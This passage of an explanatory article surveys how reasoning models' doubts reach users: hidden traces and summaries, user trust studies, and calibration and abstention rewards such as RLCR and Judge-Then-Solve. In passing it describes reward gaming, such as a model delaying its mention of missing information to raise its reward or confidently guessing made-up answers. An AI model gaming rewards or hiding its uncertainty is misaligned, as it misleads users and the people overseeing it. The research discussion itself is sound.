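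That matches the contrast Mei and colleagues found between GPQA and SimpleQA. Extra reasoning tends to improve calibration when it also improves the answers, but when the model lacks the fact it needs, more reasoning can raise its confidence without supplying that fact.

### When one answer isn't enough

Some tasks have many valid solutions, and the user wants all of them. For example, three sets of numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 6: {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. If a model lists the first two and reports 95% confidence, both sets are correct, but it has found only 67% of the solutions.

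In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on larger versions of this problem and on drawing up course timetables without clashes. They compared each model's stated confidence with the share of all valid solutions it had found. On the timetables, models that reasoned only briefly had calibration errors above 78 points. Reasoning models' errors were at least 18 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error below 10, but the open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, had errors above 56.

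Here, the more rounds of reflection the researchers allowed before stopping a trace, the more solutions the model found and the less confident it was. In a search, each new solution shows that the earlier list was incomplete, so the trace itself contains a reason to be less sure, unlike a trace that keeps returning to one wrong date or name.

Part of the overconfidence may arise because the model is rating whether the solutions it listed are valid, rather than whether the list is complete. In one test on the number problems, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on found 21% of the solutions, with a calibration error of 68 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 90%. That is far too high for the completeness of the list, but close to the 86% of listed solutions that were correct. This explanation fits the timetable problems less well. By the same calculation,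 the model's average confidence there was about 87%, but it found only 10% of the possible timetables, and 55% of those it listed were valid.

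## What do users see of the trace, and how do they read its doubts?

Users of most commercial models can't read the trace, so those who distrust a model's stated confidence can't check what its doubts were about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the trace and offer a summary instead, which apps get only if their developers ask for it.

### What the providers show

The companies explain this in their developer guides: OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. For an older Claude model, the table also draws on AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

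| Model | What an app gets by default | The most an app can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full trace | Full trace |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer | Answer only | Summary |
| GPT-5.5 | Answer only | Summary |
| Gemini 3 | Answer only | Summary |
| Open models (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss) | Full trace | Full trace |

An app that gets a summary can display it, hide it behind a click or ignore it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how to choose a thinking level but not what users see of the reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says Agent Studio users can see the "full thinking process". Since Google's programming interface outputs only summaries, "full" may mean the whole summary.

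Anthropic says it shows summaries instead of full traces to prevent misuse, and that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner. It doesn't specify the misuse, but it probably means training other models on the traces, since many smaller models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's. Several newer Claude models may also refuse when asked to write out their reasoning in the answer. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces as reasons for hiding them. Google recommends its summaries for insight and debugging but doesn't explain why it withholds the full traces.

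In February 2025, OpenAI began to show ChatGPT users more of o3-mini's reasoning steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) attributes the change to competition from rivals such as DeepSeek. OpenAI said it wanted to make the model's thinking easier to understand.

Anyone who runs an open model can see its full trace, but users of an app built on the model may not. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, yet *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, a Chinese translation of its guide to handling the traces, advises developers not to show them to end users. It allows developers to show a summary, and suggests that the traces may be useful for interpretability research.

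### Does summarising remove doubt?

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but it is unclear whether an unresolved doubt would count as one. The summary is written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, so a "maybe" in it is the second model's wording.

A summary can also contain hedges that have nothing to do with the answer. In OpenAI's example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the answer as "a well-known fact" but also includes the words "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". A simple search for hedges would count the "might", although it concerns only the style of the reply.

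The main figures on hedging in summaries come from SELFDOUBT. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35.4% of thought summaries, compared with 17.7% of full traces. They put the difference down to compression. But they compared summaries from three models with full traces from four others, and the models differed enormously:

| Model | Text | Share with no hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% |
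| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Full trace | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Full trace | 4.3% |

Among the full traces, 28% of those from the two gpt-oss models had no hedges, compared with 7% of those from the two Qwen models. That difference is bigger than the one between summaries and full traces, and compression can't explain it. Gemini's summaries also had hedges more often than any model's full traces, perhaps because the method builds a separate list of hedges for each model and Gemini's list included a stock phrase from its summaries.

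Length makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Suppose hedges occur at random, at a rate of 2 per 1,000 words. A 2,000-word trace would have a 2% chance of containing none, while a 200-word summary would have a 67% chance. The summary would look far more confident even if the summariser had kept hedges at the same rate.

Whatever summaries lose, the hedges left in them still predict errors. The hedge-to-verify ratio had an average AUROC of 0.729 for the models with summaries and 0.767 for those with full traces. When a summary had no hedges, Claude was right 98.1% of the time and Grok 94.8%. (These figures have the same problem, because the two groups contain different models.)

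To find out what summarising does, researchers would need to compare each trace with its own summary:

1. An open model answers a set of questions, and the researchers keep its traces.
2. Another model summarises each trace, with instructions similar to a commercial provider's.
3. People mark each doubt in the trace as resolved or unresolved.
4. They check whether the summary of that trace mentions it.

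The third step matters because a good summary should leave out most of the doubt. Suppose the traces contain 400 resolved doubts and 40 unresolved ones, and the reader needs to know about the unresolved ones. A summariser that keeps 38 of the unresolved doubts and none of the others removes 91% of the doubt but keeps nearly everything the reader needs. One that keeps 20 resolved doubts and 10 unresolved ones removes 93%, but it omits three-quarters of the unresolved doubts.

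Outside researchers can do this with open models, but only the providers can do it for their own systems, because nobody else has both the traces and the summaries.

### Do people judge answers better with a trace?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the most direct test of how traces affect readers. Its participants were high school graduates, and most couldn't check the answers themselves because the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

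The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
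| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's results, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people with a trace made better judgments overall (60.4% correct, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer). These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

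The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 41.9% among people who saw a trace and 47.3% among those who saw only the answer, the highest of any group. These figures don't support the paper's claim that traces increased false trust. It is fair to criticize traces for not helping people catch mistakes, as people who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

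Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so it could be off by ten points or more. The trace's effect on right answers is probably real. Palod and colleagues' main recommendation is to show people arguments on both sides, but the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers when people saw them could easily be due to chance.

The participants probably didn't read the traces closely either. The researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. At a normal reading speed, that is enough time to read about 600 words. A doubt in the middle of a trace several thousand words long would be easy to miss.

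### Does visible doubt warn readers or reassure them?

Visible doubts could plausibly lower a reader's trust in the answer or raise it. Two conflicting answers in the seating trace, 720 and 240, plainly warn the reader that something is wrong. But someone who sees "wait, let me double-check" several times may conclude that the model has been careful, and trust the answer more.

The best evidence that doubt works as a warning comes from hedges in answers. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal version, "It's not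 clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

Inconsistencies can work as a warning too. Palod and colleagues cite a later study by Kim and others (2025), which found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

These results may not apply to traces. A hedge at the start of an answer applies to the whole answer and is hard to miss, whereas a trace may contain forty expressions of doubt, most of them about steps the model later settled. Errors are only slightly more likely after a hesitant trace, so a reader who rejected every answer that followed one would mostly reject correct answers.

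In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 56.5% of the traces helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply a much smaller difference in accuracy, with about 45% of the answers wrong in the first case and 56% in the second. Readers' sense of whether a trace was helpful was somewhat related to accuracy, but they relied on it too much. Because half of all the answers in this experiment were wrong, this did more harm when they found the trace helpful. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time after helpful traces and 66.7% after unhelpful ones.

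This fits the idea that traces reassure people when they look like competent work. Palod and colleagues suspect that familiar problem-solving language has this effect. But they didn't record how much doubt each trace contained, so hesitant traces could have been among the helpful or the unhelpful ones.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern with reasoning that contained planted errors. People noticed fewer of the errors when they agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more. The researchers conclude that trust mostly reflects agreement with the verdict rather than the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, but missing the errors could also explain the higher trust, since someone who hasn't spotted an error has no reason to trust the model less.

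No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of doubt in a trace by showing people the same trace and answer with and without the hesitant phrases, for both right and wrong answers. Without such an experiment, the case for putting hedges in the answer is much stronger than the case for expecting readers to find the doubt in a trace. Even cues designed to help readers can mislead them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations raised trust in answers that they barely supported.

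### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Readers can use a doubt in a trace as a warning only if they know whether it affected what came next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can judge this. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B generated for simple GSM8K problems.

The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, kept the rest and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it. They then showed people the trace with four earlier sentences marked, one of which was a cause, and asked them to find the cause. As a hint, people also saw how the later sentence would start if the cause were missing.

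In one question, which used the problem about James's sprints, the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead wrote one starting "So first, maybe I should find". The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice but was incorrect.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a science background or experience with AI. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

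Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in the trace doesn't match how the model uses the text. In the sprint example, a filler phrase that most readers would skip changed the next step. So we shouldn't assume that a "hmm" is irrelevant because it looks like padding, or that a sentence is important because it contains the key number.

However, the test may underestimate how well people understand the trace. The question gives the 60 metres, so the model can recover the number after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. A reader who picks that sentence has understood where the number comes from, but gets no credit. The method also can't test the sentence immediately before the one to be explained, even though that sentence is often the most obvious cause.

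Accuracy also differed greatly between the models. People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Readers may therefore have some idea of how sentences in DeepSeek-R1's traces depend on each other, but mistaken intuitions about Qwen3-32B's.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people can interpret doubt. The models solved all of these problems, and the later sentence in each question was a step in the trace, not the final answer. Deleting the "hmm" changed the order of the work, but the answer would still have been 540 metres.

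In a more relevant task, *ReTrace* (2025), a study of visual displays for traces, asked people to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer. Researchers could compare these choices with the commitment boundary described earlier, the sentence where the answer's probability jumps. If people chose a step well after the boundary, that would suggest they mistake routine rechecking for real doubt.

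### What happens when people see only an answer?

Most users will see neither the trace nor a hedge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how the mere availability of an answer affects people. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

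The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong, so its advice gave people no good reason to answer. If the advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to criticise.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 3%.

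Money made little difference to this gap. In the third set of conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question. Those with AI available declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without the payments, compared with 41% for those without AI. The payments did make people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. The results were much the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

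In the experiment that measured confidence, when no payments were offered, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

These figures describe an extreme case, since the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly. But the experiments show that leaving an open doubt out of a final answer matters, because people who would have said "I don't know" usually accept the answer instead, and may have no later chance to catch a mistake.

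The five experiments don't show whether a hedge would have stopped it, because none of them varied how sure the advice sounded. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people would have followed "probably red, but I'm not sure" less often than "red". They might instead have declined to answer or made their own guess.

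## Can models be trained or prompted to pass their doubt on to the reader?

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to warn the reader of its doubt. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by answering and 0 by writing "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. The model also gains nothing by hedging, because "probably 240" scores the same as "240".

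This reward discourages abstention but neither encourages nor discourages hedging. It can explain why a model makes up the length of a sprint, but not why the model leaves out a "probably". The omission must have other causes, such as answer formats with no room for a hedge, example answers without hedges, or graders that prefer a confident tone.

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that nothing in the usual training reward lowers a model's confidence in its wrong answers. The obvious fix is to make the reward depend on confidence as well.

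### Rewarding an accurate percentage

In July 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method that does this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). After its reasoning, the model writes an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is a penalty that grows quickly as the confidence gets further from the result. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, it works out like this:

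| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any chance p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by setting q equal to p, which makes the average reward p². Since p² increases with p, the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

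The reward needs both the point for right answers and the penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would average −0.21. The type of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, which is common in statistics, the honest answer would average about −0.31 even with the point for right answers, so the deliberately wrong answer would still score higher.

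RLCR trains a model to guess and to estimate how likely the guess is to be right, rather than to abstain. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns a reward of at most 0, whereas a guess with a stated confidence of 30% averages 0.09. The model writes its confidence in a separate field, so an app that displays only the answer would still show "240" with no sign of doubt.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, after removing some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They trained another on mathematics. The table compares the usual reward with RLCR.

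| Training and test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

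Calibration improved a lot with almost no loss of accuracy. On new kinds of questions, though, the stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that contradicted each other.

The abstract's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration held only for new kinds of questions. On HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 before training to 0.37 after training with the usual reward, presumably because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%.

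The main alternative is to train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, this judge had the same calibration error as RLCR and a better AUROC (0.78), but on other questions its AUROC was only 0.55. RLCR also reached 0.78 on mathematics when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that included an analysis of uncertainty, but this fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

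### When the percentage doesn't move

Other groups have had mixed results with RLCR. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), RLCR almost completely corrected Qwen3-8B's overconfidence on the AIME 2024 problems. The model's average confidence fell from 76% after 40 training steps to 36% after 80, while its accuracy stayed at 37% to 38%. However, the researchers' own method led to substantially higher accuracy.

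In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), similar training had hardly any effect. Over 437 steps, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers hadn't tuned the training much, so a more careful attempt might have worked.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning can only favour confidence values that appear in some of the model's attempts. If a model nearly always states a confidence of 90% or 95%, it has little chance to learn that 30% would have scored better when its answer was wrong. In the paper's experiments, eight attempts at a question produced an average of only about five different confidence values, most of them high.

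Under those conditions, training can reduce calibration error without making wrong answers easier to tell from right ones. Fine-tuning the model on suitable confidence values beforehand roughly doubled the variety of values it gave and improved AUROC.

### What a trained percentage measures

Even when training works, the percentage a model states may not measure what its developers intended. In September 2026, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer reported in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* that they had trained ten small open models to predict their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics the researchers had left out of the training data.

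They then checked what the predictions were tracking. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option, and its consistency as how far its probability is concentrated on any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

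In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, one Qwen model's predicted accuracy correlated more strongly with its actual accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). On medical questions about new topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, even when it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all the models, predictions tended to follow consistency more closely as the questions became less like the training data.

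This is plausible because a model that has learned a false claim from its training text may repeat it as reliably as a true one. Its output then gives no sign of the error.

The study didn't test RLCR, and its models wrote no traces. The researchers trained a small readout of the hidden states, along with adjustments to the model that left it unable to answer questions. Still, the result fits RLCR's much larger calibration error on new kinds of questions. If it also holds for reasoning models, a trained percentage would warn readers when a model switches between 240 and 720, but not when it gets 240 every time.

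### Making abstention pay

When a question lacks a necessary fact, an abstention is a better warning than a low percentage. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a reward that can make abstaining the best choice. Given a confidence target t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − t by answering. It should abstain if the target is 50%, since answering would average −0.2, and answer if the target is 20%, since answering would average +0.1.

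This is closely related to RLCR. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target, the RLCR reward equals twice the model's average score over all targets from 0 to 1.

A threshold on confidence doesn't ensure that a model acts on a gap it has found, and the abstention tests showed that models often detect missing information and answer anyway. Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve to prevent this. The model has to work in a fixed order:

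1. It lists what the question provides and checks whether anything is missing.
2. It writes a verdict, either "answerable" or "unanswerable".
3. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it stops reasoning and abstains. Otherwise it solves the problem.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning. The reward gives one point for acting on the verdict and another for the right outcome. It also includes smaller adjustments for length and a reward for following the format.

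When the sprint problem omits the length of a sprint, a model that writes "unanswerable" and abstains earns 2 points, not counting any for format or response length. If it writes "answerable" and gives 540, it earns 1 point because its answer is at least consistent with its verdict. If it writes "unanswerable" but still gives 540, it earns 0.

The table compares this method with two simpler ones: a prompt that tells the model to check for missing information first, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome.

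| Method | DeepSeek 14B: abstained on unanswerable questions | DeepSeek 14B: right on answerable ones | Qwen3-30B: abstained on unanswerable questions | Qwen3-30B: right on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reward for outcome only | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

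With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. Qwen3's remaining problem was detecting the gaps. The extra training barely changed its detection rate, which was 72.8% with the prompt alone and 72.9% after training. The DeepSeek model's rate rose from 56.5% to 88.7%.

However, the DeepSeek model also abstained on 7.6% of the answerable questions, and Qwen3 on 5.3%. Some of the withheld answers would have been wrong anyway, since the DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 8.2% to 5.6% of the answerable questions.

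Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the DeepSeek model would avoid about 35 made-up answers but lose about 48 correct ones. With 100 unanswerable questions, it would avoid 70 and lose 45. Gu and colleagues argue that losing some correct answers is worthwhile in medicine, where a made-up answer can do more harm than a refusal.

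The method teaches models to say when a question lacks necessary information, but not when they don't know the answer. For answerable questions, the outcome part of the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 by answering and −1 by abstaining. This gives it an even stronger incentive to guess on hard questions than the usual reward does.

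### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a different approach. Their reward doesn't require a verdict at the start, but it penalises reasoning that continues after the trace first mentions that something is missing:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the gap. Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains. The reward is 0.625 if the trace has 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it has 12.

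The researchers used this reward to train four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the main text, or 14.7% according to the abstract. The traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty shortened the traces even more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

A reward with no efficiency term also improved abstention and reduced accuracy by only 2 points, although the paper's title attributes the improvement to efficient reasoning. Much of the gain may well come from the training setup, in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable and both rewards treated abstaining on them as correct. The efficiency term had a clearer effect on length. On unanswerable questions, the average trace shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591 with the term and to 1,170 without it.

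### What prompts can change

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) describing when a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It raised abstention on *AbstentionBench* for both chat and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. As the table above shows, Gu and colleagues' prompt did as well as reinforcement learning on outcomes, but it reduced accuracy on answerable questions slightly more.

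Gani and colleagues had no such success prompting reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully. One of their prompts asked for this, and another also told the models that they had good awareness of their own confidence. Similar prompts had worked on chat models in earlier research. In the tests on reasoning models, accuracy improved, but the average faithfulness score barely changed under any of the three measures of internal confidence.

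These results are compatible because Kirichenko and colleagues scored the final answer, while Gani and colleagues scored the steps of the trace. With the system prompt, a model might write the same hesitant trace about the sprints as before, then end with "the length of a sprint isn't given" instead of "540". The answer would then count as a correct abstention instead of a failure, but the trace's faithfulness score would stay the same.

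The instructions also differ in difficulty. A model can check whether a number is missing by rereading the question. To sound exactly as sure as it is, a model would have to match the wording of every step to its internal confidence, and even the researchers' three measures of that confidence give conflicting results.

Neither study shows whether a prompt can make a model write "probably 240" when its trace ends in doubt. Damani and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They told the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip this analysis, so the reward mattered far more than the instruction.

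### Filtering the answers instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the doubts in its trace to decide what to show the user. Xu did this with biographies by removing claims that had only doubtful support in the trace, which also removed some true claims.

Pandey and colleagues built a filter for whole answers with SELFDOUBT. It works in two stages:

1. If the trace contains no hedges, the filter accepts the answer. (The researchers switched this stage off for Gemini, which produced too few such traces.)
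2. Otherwise, it combines the hedge-to-verify ratio with the model's stated confidence, and accepts the answer if the combined score is at least as good as the average in 90 sample traces.

The two stages together accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers.

At these rates, about 805 of 1,000 answers would be right and 195 wrong. The filter would accept 707, including about 73 of the wrong ones. It would withhold 293, of which about 171, or 58%, would be right. A developer who deleted the withheld answers would therefore lose more correct answers than wrong ones. It makes more sense to show them with a warning, or to pass them to a person or a stronger model. The developer could also adjust the cut-off to accept fewer answers in return for higher accuracy.

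*TrigReason* describes a system in which a small model writes most of the reasoning trace. When three steps in a row contain hesitation words such as "wait" or "perhaps", a larger, stronger model writes the next step, and then the small one continues. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, adding this trigger raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 29.6%, although it activated at only 4.7% of steps. With or without the trigger, the larger model also helped in other ways, including by writing the first 20 steps.

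The system also calls on the larger model when the small one seems too sure, meaning that more than 85% of the tokens in a step had a probability above about 95%. The researchers found at least one such step in 94.6% of the traces with clear errors, while such steps made up only 38.1% of all steps. This comparison is misleading because the first figure is a share of traces and the second is a share of steps. If 38.1% of steps met the condition at random, a trace of six steps would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

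Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers switched this trigger off, which is stronger evidence for it. A filter based only on words of doubt will miss errors the model makes without hesitation.

Handing over difficult steps is meant to resolve doubt before the model answers, not to pass it on to the reader. That is better if it works, but about 70% of the answers to these competition problems were still wrong, and the method doesn't add a warning to them.

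### Too many hedges and changing traces

A model can also express too much doubt. If every answer came with "I could be wrong", readers couldn't use the phrase to decide which answers to check.

RLCR avoids the problem for percentages because it penalises underconfidence too. A model with a 90% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.81 if it states 90% and 0.65 if it states 50%. Judge-Then-Solve also penalises needless abstentions. But these rewards apply to a number or a decision to abstain, so they don't directly teach a model when to write "probably".

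Training can also change the traces that a filter depends on. Gu and colleagues compared traces on hard but answerable mathematics problems before and after the models learned to abstain with the outcome-only reward. Unproductive hesitation fell by 40% for Qwen3 and 28% for the DeepSeek model. The number of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts barely changed, rising by two out of 450 for Qwen3 and five for the DeepSeek model.

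Training a model to hesitate less when it has no reason to is good in itself, but a filter that accepts every trace without hedges would probably accept more answers afterward, even though the model was no more accurate.

The risk is greater when the reward depends directly on the trace. Under Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward, a model could write the same 40 sentences but delay mentioning the missing information until sentence 38. Its reward would rise from 0.625 to 0.975 without any gain in efficiency, and a person or program watching the trace would get the warning much later. The researchers checked for this and found that the models shortened their traces instead, with the first mention staying in about the same place or coming earlier.

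Training can change a model's reasoning trace even when the reward doesn't depend on the trace. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* explains that standard GRPO applies the same training signal to every token of an attempt. When RLCR rewards a well-chosen confidence percentage, it also reinforces all the preceding text, including any "wait" or "maybe" that had nothing to do with the choice. Developers who filter answers by counting hedges should therefore retest the filter each time the model is retrained.
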